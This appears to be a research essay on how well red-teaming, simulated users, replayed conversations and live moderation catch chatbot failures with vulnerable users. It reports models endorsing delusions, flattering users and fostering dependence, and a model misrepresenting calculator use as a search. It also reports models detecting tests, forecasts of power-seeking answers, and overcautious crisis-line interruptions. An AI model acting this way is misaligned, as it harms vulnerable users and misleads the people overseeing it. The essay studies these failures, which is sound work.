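What a red team finds depends heavily on who is on it, because testers don't choose their conversations at random. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) compared published exercises and concluded that the choice of team and the resources it has can bias which risks it investigates. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that good testing draws on a tester's own experiences, expertise and identity. For example, a tester who has watched a brother become manic knows that needing little sleep is a warning sign, and might think to mention it in passing while posing as a user.

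Most of the red teamers researchers have interviewed have expertise outside mental health. All 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The 15 participants in *Organization Matters* (2025) included engineers, product managers, contractors and one outside domain expert, whose field was risk and crisis management. These studies may not reflect the teams at large AI companies, since only three of the 22 practitioners came from industry. Companies also consult clinicians outside their red teams. By October 2025, more than 170 clinicians had helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies on mental health, rating the model's replies or advising on its approach.

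A company's priorities also shape who joins the red team. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI staff usually choose which areas to test and then recruit people to suit them. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. Those were reasonable concerns, but a chemist or security researcher has no particular reason to test the model by posing as a manic user.

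Conversations by the same tester are not independent either, because people tend to reuse an approach that has worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used 324 US crowdworkers, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. In the extreme case, if 50 testers each repeated one approach twenty times, their 1,000 conversations would reveal little more than 50 would. The researchers found that their most prolific workers did not significantly influence the main results. But they collected the data anonymously, so they couldn't check whether a worker's background affected the attacks.

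Workers on that study's main platform earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, or about six minutes per conversation.

### Failures that more conversations won't reveal

When a drug trial reports no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. In red-teaming, running more conversations addresses only the second question. If a failure occurs only under conditions that the tests never create, no number of test conversations will reveal it.

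A six-minute test conversation won't reveal a failure that begins after 200 messages. Nine conversations of ten hours each take as much time as 900 of six minutes, but 900 looks far better in a report. Automated tests can be short too. Weilnhammer and colleagues ended their conversations with simulated patients after at most ten exchanges. Tests on new accounts also miss the effects of stored memory, since a real user may have months of earlier conversations that influence each reply.

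Testers also don't get sicker between conversations, as the man in the composite case does. His mania gets worse from one evening to the next, perhaps partly because of what the chatbot told him, and he brings that worse state to the next conversation. Role-play can make up some of the difference. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team holds conversations in the role of a bereaved user, someone seeking mental health advice or someone who intends to harm themselves. But a healthy tester has to guess how each reply would affect such a person, and a company can't ethically recruit people in the middle of a manic episode to find out.

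Red teams can also miss sincere distress because it differs from an attack, as OpenAI's tests for malicious users did. Ahmad and colleagues' sample question for testers in this area is whether the model refuses to give answers that support violence or enable self-harm, but the man in the composite case asks for neither. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker draws it out on purpose, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

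Finally, somebody has to recognize the failure. If reviewers notice only half of the failures they see, the chance of finding one in each targeted conversation falls from 30% to 15%, and the company needs 19 conversations instead of nine. If reviewers think warm encouragement is good service, they will find no failures, however many conversations they read. Automated graders have the same limitation when their instructions don't describe the problem.

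### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. A prompt that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one if someone sends it a thousand times. The researchers define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behavior. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula with a separate risk for each prompt. Much of the total risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include.

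The researchers estimate those high probabilities with extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert the elicitation probability p of each of the ten riskiest test prompts into a score, −log(−log p). When they plot these scores against the logarithm of each prompt's rarity, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the number of prompts they expect after launch.

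Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful reply once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries. The probability has risen from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will produce a harmful reply 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A company could make this estimate from a test in which the model never gave a harmful reply, provided it could calculate such small probabilities directly from the model.

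Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must often have been off by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a company false confidence.

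The method also worked on ordinary instructions that nobody had written as attacks. The researchers used it to forecast how often a model given a role such as health assistant would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. But they always assumed that the test prompts came from the same distribution as the prompts after launch, and they did not study what happens when the two differ. If healthy staff write the test prompts, the forecast may cover a billion messages, but it applies to messages like theirs, not to messages from vulnerable users. The method also needs a definition of the harmful behavior that a program can check, and the experiments covered only single replies, so it doesn't solve the problem of failures that develop slowly or that nobody has defined.

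### Replaying real conversations

A company can get realistic test prompts by reusing what its users have already written. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one way to do this. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known failures, and OpenAI uses the share that fail to forecast how often the new model will fail. Some of these conversations are already long when they are cut off, so the method can test later stages of a conversation than red teamers usually reach.

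In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's conventional test, a set of difficult prompts, did so in seven.

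The results were worse for the failures most relevant to vulnerable users. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies. "Mental health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependence.

| Failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
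| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three categories, OpenAI would have forecast more accurately by assuming that nothing would change. The differences are small for mental health and self-harm. But replies that encouraged emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, and the simulation did not predict this increase. The researchers had finalized these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the actual rates.

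Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and ChatGPT's live system, and they expect to reduce those differences. Some errors may also occur because the new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation. The user was responding to the old model, so if the new model would make people more attached over several weeks, the replay would not show it. This explanation is unproven, and simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

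Finding rare failures requires a large sample, even when the sample comes from real conversations. At the actual rate of 5.2 mental health failures per 100,000 replies, OpenAI would need about 58,000 random replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Checking that many is feasible with software, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

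Finding failures that nobody has defined takes even larger samples, because one odd reply isn't enough to show a pattern. The researchers assumed that their automated search would detect a new kind of misbehavior after it appeared ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then rule out new kinds more common than about 0.003%. For a single kind of failure that graders can already recognize, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.0004%. In one case, the automated search would have found before launch that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

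Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better because of it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified nearly all conventional tests of math, coding and misconduct. But it labeled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%). Test recognition may be less of a problem in mental health testing, since Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case of a chatbot recognizing that its simulated patient was part of an audit.

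Outsiders can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. With 100,000 chats, they had a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies, and their forecasts were within about a factor of three on average. But around two-thirds of the chats contained no more than two user messages, so they are a poor place to look for slow failures. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also be less likely to confide in the chatbot.

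### The case for red teaming

Most red teamers want to show that a failure can happen, not estimate how often it does. When the harm is severe, one example may be enough to justify a repair. If a chatbot endorses stopping medication in one of nine conversations with a simulated manic user, the company doesn't need to know the exact rate before fixing the problem.

Red teamers can also notice failures that nobody had thought to test for. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and tests for this. Testers also found gaps in how the image generator DALL-E 3 handled self-harm. OpenAI used red teamers' prompts as the starting point for automated tests that it could repeat on later versions.

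Filling a test with hard cases solves much of the sampling problem, as the nine conversations show, but the results no longer estimate how often users encounter the failure. OpenAI acknowledges this about its mental health tests, for which it selects examples that are likely to draw out bad replies. For instance, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that the failure rate on OpenAI's difficult self-harm prompts rose from 5.1% with GPT-5 to 7.2% with GPT-5.1. In real conversations, the rate hardly changed, going from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies.

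If a company knows what share of its users each group makes up, it can calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying each group's failure rate by its share and adding the results, as in the calculation of 30% of 0.07%. This works only if the tested cases resemble the group as a whole. OpenAI's difficult prompts come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so the failure rate on them is probably higher than the rate at which a typical person in distress gets a bad reply.

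*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar correction to the model's replies. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. Suppose the copy gives a harmful reply to a message once in ten tries, and the original is a thousandth as likely to write those replies. The original's estimated risk is then 1 in 10,000, and estimating it takes hundreds of samples instead of tens of thousands. A company can use this method to estimate how risky its model's answer to a particular message is, but not how many people in a manic episode will send that message.

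## Evaluations that would have caught the failures

A test could have prevented harm in the spring of 2025 only if it existed by then, the harmful model did badly on it, and the company changed or delayed the release because of the result. The tests that now best expose these failures came too late. But companies already had weaker tests, and most of the methods used in the later ones were not new.

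### Tests available by April 2025

Mental health tests at the time usually consisted of single messages. A tester asked the chatbot about suicide or medication, and a grader checked whether the reply encouraged self-harm or gave unsafe medical advice. OpenAI tested its models on questions like these, and the HH update did well on the company's safety evaluations. Such tests can catch a chatbot that responds badly to an open request for help, but not one whose replies get worse over an evening of conversation.

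Evaluations can also miss a chatbot that handles ordinary distress well but goes along with delusions. *Lost in Delusion* isolates this weakness in an experiment with 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. Each conversation had two versions with the same level of distress, but the user had a delusion in only one of them.

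When the user wasn't delusional, every chatbot confirmed false beliefs in fewer than 6% of its replies. When the user was delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5%, while three smaller open models rose to 53–61%. Once a distressed user had mentioned serious harm, OLMo-3-7B, one of the three, pointed the user toward help in 37% of its replies, but in only 8% if the user was also delusional. It had still detected the distress. When the researchers had the models rate the user's distress before replying, the ratings were nearly the same with and without the delusion. A company that tested only with distressed users who weren't delusional would judge these models much safer than they are.

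Companies could also have tested for sycophancy. In 2022 Anthropic built an evaluation that measures how often a model's answer matches an opinion the user has stated. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the HH episode, Anthropic found that training on human feedback did not remove sycophancy and might encourage it. In 2023 Anthropic found that assistants trained this way gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes.

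In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Outsiders can't run them on HH, which OpenAI withdrew within days. HH would probably have done badly on a test of flattery, since it flattered people in general and OpenAI's later sycophancy test distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-5. It is less clear that the 2022 evaluation would have caught the problem, because it measures agreement with users' opinions, and a model that praises a user's terrible business plan may still disagree with the user about politics.

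Sycophancy tests can also miss subtler failures. They did not detect the targeted harm that Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced in simulation, or GPT-5's weakness in responding to delusions and mania.

EmoAgent, a research system published in April 2025, the same month as HH, was a closer match to the failures. It put simulated, emotionally vulnerable users in conversation with popular character chatbots and used clinical questionnaires to measure whether the users deteriorated. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34.4% of these conversations left the simulated user worse off. EmoAgent came too late for HH's release review, but it shows that researchers could already build such a test.

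Tests aimed at delusions followed later that year. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech published through a blog and a public code repository. Spiral-Bench simulates conversations, and a language model scores the chatbot on nine kinds of behavior. Every model Paech tested reinforced delusions. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk of suicide, came out in October 2025.

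### Simulated users with different vulnerabilities

Weilnhammer and colleagues identified vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops in the SIM-VAIL audit. The audit combines five vulnerabilities, from depression to insecure attachment, with six things a user may want the chatbot to do: confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a close companion, agree that symptoms are harmless, and admire the illness. This gives 30 user profiles, one of which closely matches the man in the composite case, who is manic and wants approval for giving up his job.

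The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 user profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. It was instructed not to ask directly for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot could not pass just by refusing forbidden requests. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if Claude judged the test complete.

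Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 risk dimensions that three psychiatrists had selected. These included reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence, playing down symptoms and giving inappropriate medical advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange separately so that the researchers could track risk over the course of a conversation.

Overall concern was highest for psychosis and mania, where it also rose most steeply over the conversation, and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The user's aim also mattered. Chatbots generally did well with users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, except when they wanted closeness or help with something risky.

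Concern was lower for healthy simulated users with the same aims, so a company could test its chatbot on healthy people who want praise and permission, get reassuring scores, and miss what happens when a manic person wants the same things.

In SIM-VAIL, GPT-4o did worse with psychosis and mania than with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and worse when users wanted approval for risky actions than when they wanted reassurance. This is the weakness that matters in the composite case. SIM-VAIL doesn't show how the HH update would have scored, because the researchers ran their tests after OpenAI had withdrawn it. They also used the developer interface, which leaves out ChatGPT's system prompt and memory.

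The test was hard but possible to pass. In 518 of the 720 conversations with eight of the chatbots, the conversation continued after a reply had scored at least 7 for concern. This happened in only two of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own replies, which probably made it look safer than it was. But in a separate check, models scored their own replies only about 0.9 points lower for concern than other models did, which is too little to explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also rated safest when Claude Opus 4.5 graded whole conversations.

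A further experiment suggests why test length matters. The researchers replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Concern over the next five exchanges was 0.41 points lower on average than in the original version. The difference was small on a ten-point scale but showed no clear sign of fading. One bad reply makes later ones somewhat more likely, and a test of single messages can't measure that effect.

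### Replaying conversations with people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues started from real conversations instead of simulated ones, using the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. Most of these people's messages had gone to GPT-4o. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and selected 589 that showed at least one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm.

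A new model reads one of these histories up to a message from the user and writes the next reply. The test scores that reply, discards it and repeats this at the user's next message, using the original conversation as context. The method resembles OpenAI's replay of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but here the researchers know that the user came to harm.

The judge, GPT-5.1, rates from 0 to 10 how strongly a reply shows the behavior in question. The reply counts if it reaches a threshold, which is 5, 7 or 9 depending on the behavior. A model's score for that behavior is

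S = Σs / ΣU

where s is 1 for a reply that counts and 0 for any other, and U is the number of replies scored in each history. If 3 of 10 replies count in one history and 3 of 5 in another, the score is 6/15, or 40%.

For three of the behaviors, the table gives the share of replies that showed each one. High numbers are bad in the first two columns and good in the third.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
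|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. The version tested dates from November 2024, so the weakness existed months before HH. GPT-5.4 endorsed them in very few replies, but newer models did not always do better. Grok 4.20, from 2026, did far worse than GPT-4 Turbo, from 2024.

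GPT-4o's rerun scores are much lower than those of the original conversations, although it had written most of the original replies. This is mainly because the researchers chose conversations in which the harmful behavior had occurred. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in 40% of its replies to a certain kind of message, and researchers keep only those replies, the originals score 100% while a rerun scores about 40%. The 85.4% in the table is therefore not the rate at which GPT-4o endorsed delusions, and the lower rerun score is not evidence that the model had improved.

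Moore and colleagues give another possible reason. The people in the study talked to a complete product, with a system prompt, sometimes a memory of earlier chats, and perhaps a different version of the model. The rerun doesn't reproduce these conditions, so it may underestimate how badly the product behaved.

In the original conversations, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in only 28% of its replies. For this measure, the researchers chose histories in which it had done so at least once, so selection can't explain the low score. However, the score covers every reply, including replies to messages about other things, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot ignored 72% of users' mentions of suicide.

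### How longer conversations change the results

Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with earlier messages from the same conversation added to the start of each history. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no added messages and in 41.1% with 350. The second figure includes only conversations that had 350 earlier messages to add, so part of the difference may come from comparing different conversations.

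A separate analysis accounted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behavior. Each additional 100 messages still reduced replies that discouraged harm by about four percentage points. Delusional replies increased by about four points, and replies that claimed a close relationship by about six. The researchers found no clear effect on flattery or on help with harming oneself or others.

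OpenAI's own results for long conversations look much better. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. The two tests measure different things. In OpenAI's conversations, the user asks for self-harm instructions, and a model does well if it continues to respond safely. GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the main DelusionEval test, but that test also measures whether the model tries to talk the user out of it, which GPT-5.4 often failed to do. A company that measures only whether a chatbot facilitates self-harm would miss one that withholds dangerous information but otherwise continues the conversation as if nothing were wrong.

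### What OpenAI's October 2025 scores mean

OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three areas and used an automated grader to check the model's replies against written guides to good and bad behavior. The table shows the share of replies that passed and two other comparisons from the same announcement.

| Area | GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use | Clinicians' count of bad replies, compared with GPT-4o |
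|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% lower |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% lower |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 80% | 42% lower |

All three kinds of evidence show a real improvement, but its size depends on the measure. In the first row, the failure rate on the difficult test fell by almost nine-tenths, from 73% to 8%, while OpenAI estimates a smaller fall in real use. A test built from the known weaknesses of older models will tend to be easier for a newer model with different weaknesses.

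OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to measure it. A score of 92% therefore shows that the model had learned to avoid failures that OpenAI could describe. The score is weaker evidence about the finer points, on which even the clinicians who rated replies often disagreed. A clinician may see no meaningful difference between two models that score a few points apart near the top of the scale.

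The clinicians' comparison is the only one that includes GPT-4o, the model in use during the worst known cases. OpenAI gives only the relative change, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, and a company would treat those results differently.

### Results for models in use in 2026

The broadest recent comparison, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), tested chatbots as the public could use them between May and July 2026. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each simulated person had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot while having suicidal thoughts, and ten more while planning suicide. GPT-5.4 then checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful chatbot behavior, including validating harmful beliefs, replacing professional care and discouraging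 human contact.

Among the companion apps, at least five instances of harmful behavior appeared in 85–93% of conversations with three Character.AI characters and in 77% of those with Replika. Among the general chatbots, the figure was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even the two safest chatbots behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

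A model could recognize the crisis and still respond badly. Grok 4.3 recognized it in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. Averaging results across the stages of a crisis would also hide how differently models responded when the user moved from suicidal thoughts to planning. The share of conversations with at least five harmful instances fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3.

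Tests that concentrate on medicine and suicide could also miss failures in conversations about spirituality and relationships. In the *Lost in Delusion* experiment, chatbots reinforced harm most when the delusion was spiritual or messianic. Willison notes that Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

These results show that a general-purpose chatbot can now do fairly well on tests that GPT-4o would probably have failed. But in mid-2026, companies were still offering products that failed a basic test of suicidal conversations.

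### Simulated users and automated judges

A language model writes the messages of a simulated manic user, so they may not resemble a real patient's. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked this with 27 doctors, who rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. But plausible messages don't show that the simulation reproduces the course of an illness, which can get worse from one evening to the next. DelusionEval avoids this problem by using real people's words, although those people cannot react to the new model. GPT-4o showed serious weaknesses in both tests, which makes the finding more credible because the tests have different main flaws.

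Automated judges call for more caution. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Opus 4.5's and GPT-5.2's ratings of the conversations correlated at about 0.9, but two models can make the same mistakes. The doctors' ratings of single exchanges correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's and at only 0.41 with one another's. The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was modest. Of the 27 doctors, 17 didn't name a specialty, and none of the other 10 named psychiatry.

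Disagreement about single replies matters less when a company compares average ratings. By another measure, one doctor's rating had a reliability of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. If r is the reliability of a single rating and raters make independent errors, the reliability of the average of k ratings is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For ten doctors, the formula gives a reliability of 0.82. A company could therefore use a panel of doctors to check the conversations it bases a release decision on, and rely on an automated judge for the rest.

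Agreement is probably better where clinical standards are clearer. Suhas and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.77 among clinicians who rated suicide conversations for VERA-MH, and 0.81 between the automated judge and the clinicians' consensus. The judge in DelusionEval matched human labels 78% of the time. Its thresholds are set to limit false alarms, so it probably misses some bad replies.

The judge in Liao and colleagues' study has been checked less. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behavior, but the published validation doesn't compare the judge's scores with experts' scores for the same conversations. The judge also came from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the chatbots that did well. That is a reason to doubt small differences in the ranking, but little reason to doubt the gap between 17% and 83%.

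### Hindsight, and training to pass the test

A test for a failure is easy to design after the failure has happened. Moore and colleagues looked for behaviors they had found in the logs of people who were harmed, and nobody could have collected those logs beforehand. DelusionEval therefore can't show that OpenAI overlooked an available test.

The underlying risk was known before 2025. Clinical guidance cited in *Lost in Delusion*, some of it from 2013 and 2014, already advised acknowledging a patient's distress without endorsing the delusion. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated vulnerable users in 2024. A company could have combined the guidance with simulated users to build a rough version of SIM-VAIL before HH. Computing costs were not a serious obstacle, since running and grading DelusionEval on GPT-4o cost about $100. Most of the expense was staff time, because eight researchers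 had to review the conversations by hand.

Once a test exists, a company can train its models to pass it. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that fixed sets of questions lose their value this way, and SIM-VAIL generates new conversations each time. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 before Moore and colleagues published DelusionEval, so the model's low rate of endorsing delusions on DelusionEval suggests that its training taught it more than how to pass OpenAI's own test. This evidence isn't fully independent, since most of the original conversations took place with OpenAI's models and the company may have had copies.

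A model can also score well on one measure while getting worse on another. On DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 claimed a close relationship with the user far less often than GPT-4o did. But in real conversations, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance much more often than GPT-5.2 did. These results don't contradict each other, because they cover different behavior and different users, but a company that looked only at the DelusionEval result would have missed the increase.

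### Whether safety training can make a chatbot less helpful

Suhas and colleagues argue that training a model to be safe can make it clinically harmful. They tested four models as therapists in 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and learns that the distress is bearable. The models often interrupted to tell the patient to breathe slowly or notice the room, or to offer a crisis line. These responses are mistakes in this treatment because they help the patient avoid the memory.

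The models acknowledged the patient's distress in nearly every scenario, so they would have done well on a test that rewards warmth. At the highest level of risk, however, three of the four scored only 0.22–0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. People who confide in ChatGPT are not usually doing structured exposure therapy, and Suhas and colleagues accept that telling a person "you are safe" is harmless in ordinary conversation. They compared finished models rather than one model with and without safety training, so they can't establish that the training caused the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only two of the 274 cases in which a model inappropriately mentioned a crisis line, which suggests that a model can be both safe and better at recognizing therapy.

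The steepest decline is also based on just six scenarios. Agreement among the three automated judges on therapeutic appropriateness was low, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

If a test counts only harmful replies, a chatbot can get a perfect score by sending everyone to a crisis line. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at not confirming delusions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of the user's feelings, scoring 0.71 to GPT-5.5's 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human raters agreed much less about dismissiveness than about safety, so the exact gap is uncertain. A useful test would score both the safety of replies and how they treat the user's feelings. SIM-VAIL, for example, includes the therapeutic quality of replies among its 13 dimensions.

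### Whether a bad score would have stopped a release

A sycophancy test would have had the best chance of changing the decision on HH, because a bad score would have given the uneasy testers a measurement to support their concerns. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler as saying that OpenAI's rules for model behavior had a whole section against sycophancy, so the company could not easily have dismissed such a score as irrelevant.

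Whether an evaluation would have caught the failures in other releases depends on the score the company required. If OpenAI's psychosis and mania test had existed in August 2025 with a passing score of 90%, GPT-5 would have failed with 27%. But blocking it would have left people with GPT-4o, which may have been worse. OpenAI's October announcement gives no automated score for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't compare the two models.

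A company can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the one it would replace, and by setting a minimum score for the most dangerous failures. Such a comparison would have revealed a problem with GPT-4o. On DelusionEval, 32% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies were classed as delusional, a category that includes endorsing delusions and claiming to be sentient, compared with 50% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: about 15 to 22 percentage points).

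A company can still release a model after an evaluation clearly shows a problem. OpenAI replaced HH with GG to keep GG's technical gains, even though people had also found GG sycophantic. A sycophancy score would have shown how much flattery came with those gains, but OpenAI could still have decided to accept it.

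## What companies look for in live conversations

After releasing a chatbot, a company has real messages from vulnerable users and no longer has to imagine what they might write. Whether it notices a failure depends on what its programs search for in those messages and what happens when they find it.

### From a score to an action

Live monitoring usually begins with a classifier that scores each message for harms such as violence or self-harm. The system flags any message that scores above a threshold set by the company. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. Depending on the company's rules, a flag can block a reply, put the conversation in a reviewer's queue, or only add a line to a log.

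A company can also grade a random sample of conversations to estimate how common a problem is. If it samples one user in a thousand, it can learn that a failure is spreading, but it will miss about 999 of every thousand people affected. To help particular people, it has to score everyone's messages.

The best threshold for flagging a conversation depends on what the company does next. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If a novelist's conversation is moved by mistake, the novelist gets a more cautious reply. Calling the police by mistake can do serious harm, so that step needs much stronger evidence. Banning the account, a standard response to abuse, makes little sense for someone in distress who has broken no rule and may continue the conversation with a less careful chatbot.

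Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for distress among users in early 2025. The company's searches, including a legally required one for child exploitation material, were designed to find people misusing ChatGPT rather than people it might harm, as were the safety evaluations of the time. By November 2025, the company was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

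### The moderation record in the Raine case

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation technology analyzed every message and image their son sent between September 2024 and his death in April 2025. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed on their behalf, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

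If these figures are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold for a flag was low. A company might reasonably decline to send every such message to a reviewer. But 23 messages would have been flagged even at a threshold of 90%, and the rising weekly count was a warning that didn't depend on any single score.

The complaint also alleges that the last image the teenager uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Anyone who had read his earlier messages would have understood the danger, but a classifier that scores each item separately doesn't have that context.

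The lawyers could have produced the scores themselves, because OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers and anyone with a saved conversation can score it afterwards. Scores produced that way would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what its live system recorded at the time. The complaint makes the more serious allegation that the system documented the crisis "in real-time".

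According to the complaint, OpenAI's documentation lists the classifier's accuracy on self-harm content as up to 99.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a search for something rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. OpenAI also said in its filing that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, he also told ChatGPT he had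 repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

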